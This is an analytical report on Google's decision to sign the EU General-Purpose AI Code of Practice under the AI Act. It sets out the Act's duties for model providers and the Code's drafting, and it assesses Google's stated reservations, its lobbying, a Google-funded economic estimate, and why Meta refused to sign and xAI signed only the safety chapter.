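# Google's decision to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

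## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the Code written to meet them

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build large AI models, such as Google, which builds Gemini. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024.

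Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but warned in the same statement that the Code and the Act could depart from EU copyright law, expose trade secrets and slow AI in Europe. Meta had already refused to sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed one of the three chapters. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance another way.

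### Which models and companies fall under the rules

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the models underneath them. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the legal definition alongside the classification rules. The definition covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It excludes unreleased models still in research or prototyping.

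Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that use training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which is a small model by current standards. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that are too narrow and models below it that are general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

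The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company has its headquarters and whether it offers the model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a feature inside an app. Google is therefore responsible for Gemini even when a European user uses it only inside another Google product. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models under the rules. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

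### What Article 53 asks of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, contains four main duties. A provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
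- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular find and respect opt-outs, the machine-readable statements by which rightsholders forbid the mining of their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

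Of these documents, only the training data summary has to be public. The technical documentation is much more detailed, covering architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the authorities that receive it must keep it confidential. Trade secret protection also applies to the information a provider gives to companies building on its model. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

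Open-source developers get a partial exemption. They need not prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative if the licence is truly free, the model's weights and architecture are public, and they do not charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and a training data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### The 10^25 threshold and what Article 55 adds

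Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure this directly, lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

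Once a model reaches the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, it treats those duties as having applied from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't delay them by contesting the classification.

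Those extra duties are in Article 55. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* carries, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
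- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The compute threshold is a crude proxy and has quickly become outdated. In July 2025 the law firm Mishcon de Reya observed in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that almost all frontier models already passed it easily. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. A higher threshold would relieve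 smaller developers but would hardly help Google, whose leading models are among the most capable on the market.

### Why the Act relies on a code

These duties are worded very generally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not explain how, which leaves developers unsure whether they comply and regulators unsure what to demand. The requirements for a "sufficiently detailed" summary and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity create the same uncertainty.

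EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that providers may rely on until a standard exists. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office organises the drafting, may invite every provider to take part, and aims for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules, which gave even companies that disliked the idea of a code some reason to help write one.

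The drafting began with a public consultation, in which the European Commission received almost 430 submissions. Independent chairs and vice-chairs then led four working groups. They released a first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024) and a second on 19 December. The deadline for written comments on a third draft was 30 March 2025. According to the European Commission, model providers had their own workshops alongside the general meetings.

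The Commission had planned to present the final text in April 2025, and the legal deadline was 2 May. The Code came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks after that deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. Malta's data protection authority reported over 1,000 contributors, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Mishcon de Reya noted that, at the end of the process, the drafters dropped qualifiers such as "reasonable endeavours" in favour of more prescriptive commitments.

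The European Commission and the member states were still reviewing the Code on 22 July, after its publication. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, later endorsed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter centres on the Model Documentation Form, where a signatory records facts such as the model's size, architecture, training method, data sources and energy use. The signatory keeps the form up to date for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, but does not have to publish it.

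Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory adopts a copyright policy, keeps its web crawlers from bypassing paywalls or scraping known piracy sites, and respects opt-outs such as those in a website's robots.txt file. It also takes measures against outputs that reproduce protected works and gives rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most detailed and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they assess and limit such risks, and give the AI Office a Model Report on each model. Before a major decision such as a release, they identify the risks (above all weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable.

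### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Accounts from the time often confuse the first two dates. The Star, for example, reported in July 2025 that companies had until August 2026 to comply. The European Commission expected them to comply from August 2025, but could not yet punish those that did not. A Gemini model that Google released in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a new model released that autumn had to meet the rules from the day of its release.

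The EU has since postponed some of the Act's rules, but not those for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement of the model rules was due to begin. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were to apply from August 2026, until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Lawmakers said the main reasons were delays to technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They did not change the provisions that set the dates for models, and the National Law Review lists the model rules among those not delayed. On 31 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that enforcement would start on time, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*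 (2026).

In 2026, the EU used the Omnibus to delete the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. That power could have been used to make the voluntary Code the groundwork for binding rules, which Mishcon de Reya had suspected in July 2025 might happen. The EU removed it because it considered that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

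### Positions and pressure in July 2025

By 22 July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had said they would sign. Meta had said it would not, explaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Google had not yet committed.

Companies were deciding whether to sign the Code during a campaign to "stop the clock" on the whole AI Act. In early July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral also promised that month to sign the Code, so a company could support the Code and still want the Act delayed. The US government had objected to the Code itself in April, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against adopting the draft.

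The Commission refused to pause, and the duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. A year later, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left the model rules in place, giving the companies behind the letter part of what they had wanted.

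## Google's position: sign the whole Code and object in public

Google accepted all three chapters of the Code. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the decision on 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for models began to apply. Much of his three-paragraph statement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, criticises the rules Google was agreeing to follow.

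Google criticized the Code publicly but signed all of it, so it has the same commitments as a full signatory that raised no objections. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would sign in full despite its reservations on copyright and innovation. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* described both companies as adherents with strong reservations, although xAI signed only one chapter.

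### What Walker wrote

Walker began by placing Google among "several other companies, including U.S. model providers". He may have mentioned the American companies with Washington in mind. The US government was still pressing the EU to delay enforcement, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025).

Walker then expressed the hope that the Code, "as applied", would give European citizens and businesses access to secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available. "As applied" matters because the Code leaves the AI Office plenty to decide, such as how much detail a Model Report needs. Google was reserving judgement until it saw how the Office would interpret the text. The hope was about access and speed, and apart from the word "secure", Walker wrote nothing about reducing the risks that the Code's longest chapter addresses.

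Walker then conceded that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the drafters' first version did, and he thanked them for the chance to comment.

Walker then raised three reservations in a single sentence. He said that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets "could chill" the development and deployment of models in Europe. He did not cite any article of the Act or measure of the Code, or explain whose approvals he meant. He also directed the complaint at the Act and the Code together, which makes it hard to test.

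Walker closed by promising that Google would work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate and responsive" as AI changes. He also promised that Google would be "an active voice" for a pro-innovation approach, meaning it would go on lobbying.

### From "wrong direction" to signature

Six months earlier, Google had sounded much more like Meta. In February 2025, when the second draft was under discussion, Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" and Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

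German records give a more detailed account of the objections, since lobbyists there must register their submissions to parliament and government. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers on the Code from Google Germany. Google sent the first to the economics ministry on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft of the Code came out. It sent the longest, at 102 pages, to the same ministry in January 2025.

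On 25 February Google sent the digital ministry a seven-page paper marked confidential, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which several model providers had written together for the Code's drafters. The paper does not name the providers and says it may not fully express each company's views, so it is good evidence of what Google was willing to put forward but weaker evidence of its priorities.

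This paper explains all three of Walker's reservations at greater length. On copyright, the companies argued that the draft let the AI Office interpret EU copyright law, which is a job for the courts, and that it might extend that law to conduct outside the EU. They also said it reversed the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that they had not infringed. They wanted the drafters to delete a duty to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, and they opposed opt-outs for individual works because no authoritative register shows who owns what.

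The companies objected on trade-secret grounds to disclosing exact parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, and each stage of training. They proposed giving broad size bands instead of exact counts, and a general statement about testing instead of full results.

The paper discusses delay and workload at length, though it does not mention "approvals". The draft required providers to repeat evaluations every six months, but the companies wanted to repeat them only after a material change to a model. They considered the separate pre-deployment measures unnecessary for a provider that had already dealt with risks during training.

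The draft would have given outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings, which the companies called a "red line". They wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and argued that deeper access would endanger security and intellectual property. Yet in the same paper they asked the drafters to delete two measures on protecting stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, arguing that existing law already protects the weights.

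The final Code met some of these demands and rejected others:

| Demand in February 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Delete the duty to check datasets obtained from others | Met: the Copyright chapter contains no such measure |
| Take large-scale discrimination off the list of systemic risks | Met: the four risks that the Code names do not include it, though signatories must still look for further risks |
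| Make outside evaluation optional, especially for models that add no new risk | Partly met: outside evaluation remains the rule, with an exemption for models similar in safety to one already assessed |
| Delete the measure against overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely | Partly met: signatories must instead prevent outputs that reproduce protected works |
| Leave out details of size, architecture and energy use | Rejected: the Model Documentation Form asks for them, but signatories need not publish it |
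| Drop the contact point for rightsholders' complaints | Rejected |
| Require only "reasonable efforts" to respect opt-outs | Rejected: the drafters removed qualifiers of this kind |

The third draft of the Code weakened the duty on datasets from suppliers, and the final version removed it. The second draft asked signatories to seek assurances from those suppliers that they complied with copyright law. As Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains, the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had respected robots.txt.

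So Walker's concession was accurate, and others in industry shared it. On the day the Code came out, the German digital association Bitkom said in its press release *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the drafters had simplified the Code and brought it closer to the wording of the Act, but it also warned of difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy. Organisations outside industry were less pleased with how the drafts were changing. In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Communia called the revised text a "mixed bag" and complained in its headline that "copyright transparency is unwanted, and it shows".

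It is harder to say how much of this Google achieved. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed in spring 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting, and CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google among the companies they named. Euronews (2025) reported that the groups said these companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, and that the Commission denied giving them more access. The groups published before the final text existed, so their report cannot explain the last round of changes. The overlap between the February demands and the July text shows that the drafters moved towards the companies on several points, but not that they did so because Google asked.

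### The €1.4 trillion estimate

The only figure in Walker's statement is his claim that Europe could boost its economy "by 8% (€1.4 trillion) annually by 2034" if AI spreads promptly and widely. He does not cite the source, Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024). Google commissioned that study, as its then head for Europe acknowledged when the company publicised it (Brittin (2024), in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*).

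The consultants used a method that economists at Goldman Sachs had developed. They took 39 kinds of work activity from an American database of occupations and estimated the share of each that generative AI could automate, assuming that it could do none of the harder ones. They applied the results to European jobs and concluded that generative AI would assist workers in 61% of them, could replace most of the work in 7%, and would leave the remaining 32% unaffected.

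Assisted workers account for most of the gain, €1.0 to €1.1 trillion. People who find other work with the time or jobs that AI frees up add €300 to €350 billion, but some of the new jobs are less productive, which subtracts €50 to €100 billion. The total is €1.2 to €1.4 trillion, and Walker quoted the top of the range. *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025), a follow-up study by Implement Consulting Group made with Google, repeats the 8% but gives €1.2 trillion, the bottom of the range.

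"Annually" is also easy to misread. The consultants estimated that in the peak year, about a decade away, the EU's output would be 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, not that it would grow by 8% a year. They cautioned that ordinary growth forecasts may already include part of this gain, since they assume some benefit from new technology.

The result depends heavily on adoption and on what happens to displaced workers:

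| Scenario | Addition to EU output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Widespread adoption, more powerful AI | 10% |
| Widespread adoption (the main scenario) | 8% |
| Widespread adoption, but displaced workers do not find new work | 5% |
| Adoption delayed by five years | 2% |

The delayed scenario comes closest to supporting Walker's argument. If regulation held back AI across the European economy for five years, the loss on these assumptions would be very large. But the consultants did not estimate whether the AI Act would cause such a delay, and they could not have done so for the Code because they did the work between November 2023 and May 2024, before any draft existed. Regulation comes up in the study mainly in surveys and policy advice. For example, 44% of small and medium-sized businesses said they worried about current or future AI rules.

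The delay modelled in the study is also much larger than the delay that a safety duty might cause. In the study, every business in Europe takes up the technology five years late, whereas a provider that spends some extra weeks on a Model Report releases one model late. The Google-funded study gives some support, on fairly optimistic assumptions, to the view that wide use of AI would be valuable for Europe, but it is no evidence that the Code puts that value at risk.

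### Why sign a text you object to

Google's decision makes sense even if all three reservations are sincere. The Act binds Google either way, so refusing to sign would have freed it only from what the Code adds to the Act. Google would then have had to design its own way of proving compliance and persuade the AI Office to accept it.

China Daily's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* (2025), a Reuters report, says the Code aims to give signatories legal certainty about how to meet the Act's requirements. That certainty is more useful to a company that releases models often, because it would otherwise have to argue how it complies each time it releases one.

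Signatories also have a group in which they discuss the Code's application with the AI Office. This is useful to Google, whose main worry is how officials will interpret an open-ended text. If it had refused to sign, it would have missed the early discussions about what the text means. Because the Code is voluntary, Google can withdraw if the application turns out badly, though it would then need a substitute at short notice and could expect questions about why it had left.

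Objecting in public adds little to the burden of signing the Code. It puts Google's complaints on record for future revisions and keeps its signature from being read as an endorsement.

This case is weakest where the Code goes beyond the Act. In February the companies complained that the draft's requirements on copyright, transparency and outside evaluation exceeded the law. Where the final text still does, Google took on work that non-signatories can try to avoid. It evidently judged that the certainty justified the extra work, or that the drafters had removed enough of it.

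### Two sceptical readings

Some observers doubt that signing means Google largely accepts the rules. On one reading, Google signed to soften them from within, and its reservations prepare for later lobbying. Whitwam (2025), in *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, noted that Google had initially opposed the Code as too harsh, and suggested that taking part makes it easier to weaken the rules.

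Google's later conduct gives this reading some support. In November 2025, a day after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Google welcomed it as a step in the right direction and asked for "bigger, and more significant strides", according to BetaNews' *Google calls on European governments to update tech regulations to embrace AI*. Google wanted more time for businesses to prepare and fewer overlapping digital rules. BetaNews observed that the company accused governments of holding back advanced technology without naming any government or giving an example. Walker later returned to Brussels and gave a speech, published as *AI turning ambition into action*, in front of a slide that put the gain from faster AI innovation in Europe at an additional €450 billion.

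Google did not hide any of this. Walker had promised in the statement that Google would be an active voice, and Google had been lobbying on the Code since before the first draft, so it would probably have pressed for lighter rules even if it had not signed. The Omnibus also did not delay the duties for models. There is good evidence that Google kept lobbying after it signed, but no good evidence that signing made the lobbying more effective.

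The other sceptical reading is that Google's warnings are overstated because signing places little burden on it. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that Google once said it could not handle removal requests under the EU's right to erasure, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Google also had a head start on the Code's most demanding chapter. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a framework for dangerous capabilities in May 2024, more than a year before the Code required signatories to have one.

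However, the final text kept several duties that the providers had asked the drafters to remove, and two large competitors thought the whole Code too much to accept. "Little" is also relative to not signing. If the Act already imposes a duty on everyone, accepting it in the Code adds almost no burden, even if the duty itself is demanding. The most plausible version of this reading is therefore only that Google found the added burden of signing bearable. That is in tension with the warning that the Code could chill AI development in Europe, but the same warning about the Act could still be right.

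### The same approach a year later

Google took a similar approach in July 2026, when it announced on the 24th that it would sign the EU's second voluntary code under the AI Act, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, presented the decision as building on the 2025 signature. But she warned that adding regulatory complexity while the technical solutions were still changing could contradict Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. She also warned that many overlapping labels and legal notices might make it harder for people to understand what they are seeing. She ended, as Walker had, by promising to work with regulators on how the code is put into practice.

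The labelling code was probably easier for Google to accept. The code encourages watermarking, which suits Google because it already had its own watermarking technology for AI-generated content, SynthID, to offer. Massin also listed Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners with which Google was promoting watermarking tools that work together. Google's acceptance of the code fits the view that it signs when complying takes little extra work.

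Google signed its second EU AI code after a year as a signatory to the first, and nine days before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. It again signed in full, complained publicly and offered to help with implementation. By then this looked like Google's settled way of dealing with the EU's AI codes, although two signatures are a small sample.

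## Meta's refusal and xAI's signature of one chapter

Meta rejected the whole Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter on 31 July, the day after Google had agreed to all three chapters. The companies' criticisms of the rules differed less than their decisions about whether to sign.

### Kaplan's statement

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign because the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, also quotes his prediction that this "over-reach" would "throttle" the most capable models in Europe and hurt European companies that want to build on them.

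Kaplan did not name any of the Code's measures. He cited an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock", which he said 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. The letter offers limited support for Meta's refusal, because it asked for a delay and one of its backers, Mistral, signed the Code.

Kaplan had been more specific in February, when the Code was still a draft. At a Meta event in Brussels, he complained that it put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). That complaint, which he left out of the July post, directly concerned Meta's business, since Meta was then the best-known Western company giving its main models away.

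### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Because Kaplan gave no examples, the argument about scope depends on examples from others in the industry. Stieffatre mentions that eight digital lobby groups told the Commission in January 2025 that the Code would add requirements "of a political or legislative nature" that the Act does not contain. The confidential paper that several model providers wrote in February was more concrete, although it does not name the companies, so Meta may or may not have been among them. Three of the things it opposed are in the final Code, one of them in altered form:

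- Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, but does not say who should do it. Under the Safety and Security chapter, outside evaluators normally have to take part.
- Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law. Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory must also take measures against outputs that reproduce protected works.
- The Copyright chapter requires a contact point for rightsholders' complaints, which Article 53 does not mention.

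Outside evaluation is the best example for Meta's claim that the Code goes "far beyond the scope" of the AI Act. A company could satisfy the wording of Article 55 by having its own staff test its model thoroughly, without outside evaluators. The measure on outputs is a weaker example, because a model that reproduces a protected book may well infringe copyright, and Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole. The contact point is a small administrative addition. Meta's claim is defensible for parts of the Safety and Security chapter but exaggerated for the Copyright chapter.

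The Act also allows a code to go further than the Act does. Article 56 required the AI Office and the AI Board to ensure that the Code covered "at least" the duties of model providers, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explained. Since the Code is voluntary, any extra measures bind only the companies that sign.

The Commission answered Meta briefly and did not address scope. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies that don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. AiNews also quotes him calling the Code "a voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark".

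Meta could reasonably answer the point about voluntariness by citing the word "benchmark". If the AI Office judged non-signatories' methods by comparing them with the Code, outside evaluation would become the expected standard even for a company that had refused it, and thirteen experts would have set that standard instead of the EU's legislature. Meta's argument about scope would then be strong, but it would be weak if the AI Office accepted quite different methods. In July 2025 nobody could know which approach the AI Office would take, because it had not yet judged anyone's compliance.

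### Does the Code create legal uncertainty?

This complaint sounds odd at first, since the Commission's main argument for signing is that it gives companies more certainty.

But the Code's commitments need interpretation too. A signatory must look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code names and decide which risks are acceptable. It also gives the AI Office a long list of specific promises to check. If a company refuses to sign, the AI Office can hold it only to the Act's general wording. A cautious lawyer might prefer a vague duty to a detailed promise, especially before anyone knows how officials will interpret the promise.

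This would justify refusing only if the Code created more uncertainty than it removed. Kaplan did not argue that it did, and most of Meta's competitors decided that it didn't. He also didn't give the Commission much time to clarify matters. On the day of his post, the Commission published its guidelines on the model rules, which settled, among other things, when a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. That question mattered more to Meta than to most companies, because many other businesses modify its models.

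### The burden on a developer that publishes its weights

Of Meta's arguments, Kaplan's complaint about open-source models is the one Google could not have made as easily, because Google keeps Gemini's weights private and people use the model through Google's servers. Meta's main models in 2025 were the Llama family, whose weights it published so that others could download, run and change them.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, filter what it produces, add a safeguard overnight, or withdraw it. A company that has published the weights can do none of this for the copies that others have made. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies. This makes several of the Code's commitments harder to meet:

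- The risk assessment has to be right before release, because the company cannot take the model back, and it has to allow for changes that strangers might make.
- To track serious incidents, the company depends on other people to report them.
- To prevent outputs that reproduce protected works, it has to change the model itself, because it cannot filter outputs on other people's machines.

The Code makes some allowances for open-source models. Part of the measure on outputs requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use, but for open-source models a warning in the documentation is enough. Developers also don't have to protect a model's weights against theft once they have published them.

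Most of the extra burden comes from the Act rather than the Code. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's use, whatever the model's licence. AiNews gives an estimate of 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations for training Llama 4, five times the systemic-risk threshold. If that is roughly right, Meta had the full duties for its largest model whether or not it signed. Refusing the Code only let Meta avoid promising to meet those duties in a particular way.

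Mistral's decision to sign complicates Meta's argument. The French company also publishes the weights of large models, including the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and it signed all three chapters. Its signature shows that a company can build its business on open weights and still find the Code acceptable. It doesn't prove that the burden is light, because Mistral is European and had other reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission.

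### Why xAI signed only the safety chapter

xAI announced its decision in a short post on X. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reproduces it. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an overreach. It did not say which other parts it meant, and did not answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. It never did sign them. The European Commission notes beside xAI's name that the company must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

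xAI had accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two lighter ones. This looks backwards if one considers only how much work each chapter involves. It makes more sense if one compares the work of signing with the work of complying alone.

The Act's safety requirements are hard to meet without the Code because the Act prescribes no method. A company would have to invent a way of assessing, say, the risk that people lose control of a model, and then persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. The documentation and copyright requirements are easier, because the Act lists what the technical documentation must cover and any large company's lawyers can write a copyright policy. So xAI signed only the safety chapter, where the Code saved it the most trouble, and stayed free to choose how to comply on documentation and copyright.

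The chapters also restrict companies in different ways. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published, called the safety text "very outcome focused", which leaves developers room to choose and improve their methods. The Copyright chapter is more specific about conduct, and its web crawler rules directly limit the data that signatories can collect.

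xAI had also promised some of the safety work already. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies that undertook to publish a framework for managing severe risks. This can explain only part of its choice, though, because Meta had made the same promise and still refused the chapter.

SpaceX, xAI's new parent company, disclosed in its *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for investors, that it was a defendant in a case about the alleged use of copyrighted works to train its models. The case is some further evidence of what xAI wants to avoid. A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to be careful about signing detailed promises on how it obtains data, since opponents may quote them in court.

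xAI has gone to court over disclosure as well. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

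The California case shows that xAI dislikes disclosure enough to spend money opposing it. The case explains less well why xAI refused to sign the Transparency chapter, because California requires publication, while the Code does not require signatories to publish their Model Documentation Form. The EU does require a public summary of training data, but that requirement comes from the AI Act and applies to xAI whatever it signs.

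### The three positions compared

| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| Chapters signed | All three | None | Safety and Security |
| Stated reason for the decision | Hopes that the Code "as applied" will give Europeans access to good AI tools | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the Act | Supports AI safety, but considers other parts harmful |
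| Objection on copyright | The rules may depart from EU copyright law | None specifically | The copyright provisions are an overreach |
| Objection on disclosure | Requirements may expose trade secrets | None specifically | None in the statement, but it refused the Transparency chapter |
| Objection on slower development | Slower approvals could "chill" AI in Europe | Overreach will "throttle" AI in Europe | Parts of the rules are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" |
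| Objection on legal scope | Only on copyright | The Code as a whole goes "far beyond" the Act | Only on copyright |

Google, Meta and xAI raised similar objections to the Code but made different decisions about signing it. Google, the only one of the three to sign the whole Code, gave the most specific list of objections. All three warned that the rules would hold back AI, and Google and xAI shared a complaint about copyright. Google's objection that the Code departs from EU copyright law was a narrower version of Meta's argument that the Code exceeds the law it is supposed to implement.

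The companies differed in how certain they sounded. Google wrote that the Act and the Code "risk slowing" AI in Europe, while Kaplan wrote that the overreach "will" throttle it, and xAI called parts of the rules harmful without qualification. Google's more tentative wording fits its choice to sign and try to influence how the AI Office applied the text. Meta objected to the text itself, which good application would not fix. But each company wrote its short public statement to justify a decision, so the difference in tone may be a result of the decisions rather than a cause.

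Timing probably mattered too. Meta had released Llama 4 in April 2025, early enough to have until August 2027 to make it comply, and did not release its next flagship model until April 2026. In the nine months between the refusal and that release, refusing had little downside for Meta, and it strengthened the campaign for a pause while the Commission might still have agreed to one. Google was releasing new versions of Gemini much more often, so it had no such gap.

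### Meta's closed and open models in 2026

Meta still refuses to sign the Code. In autumn 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. In late October, Kitson (2026) still described the company as refusing in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The Commission's powers over model providers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, have applied to Meta and other providers since August (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

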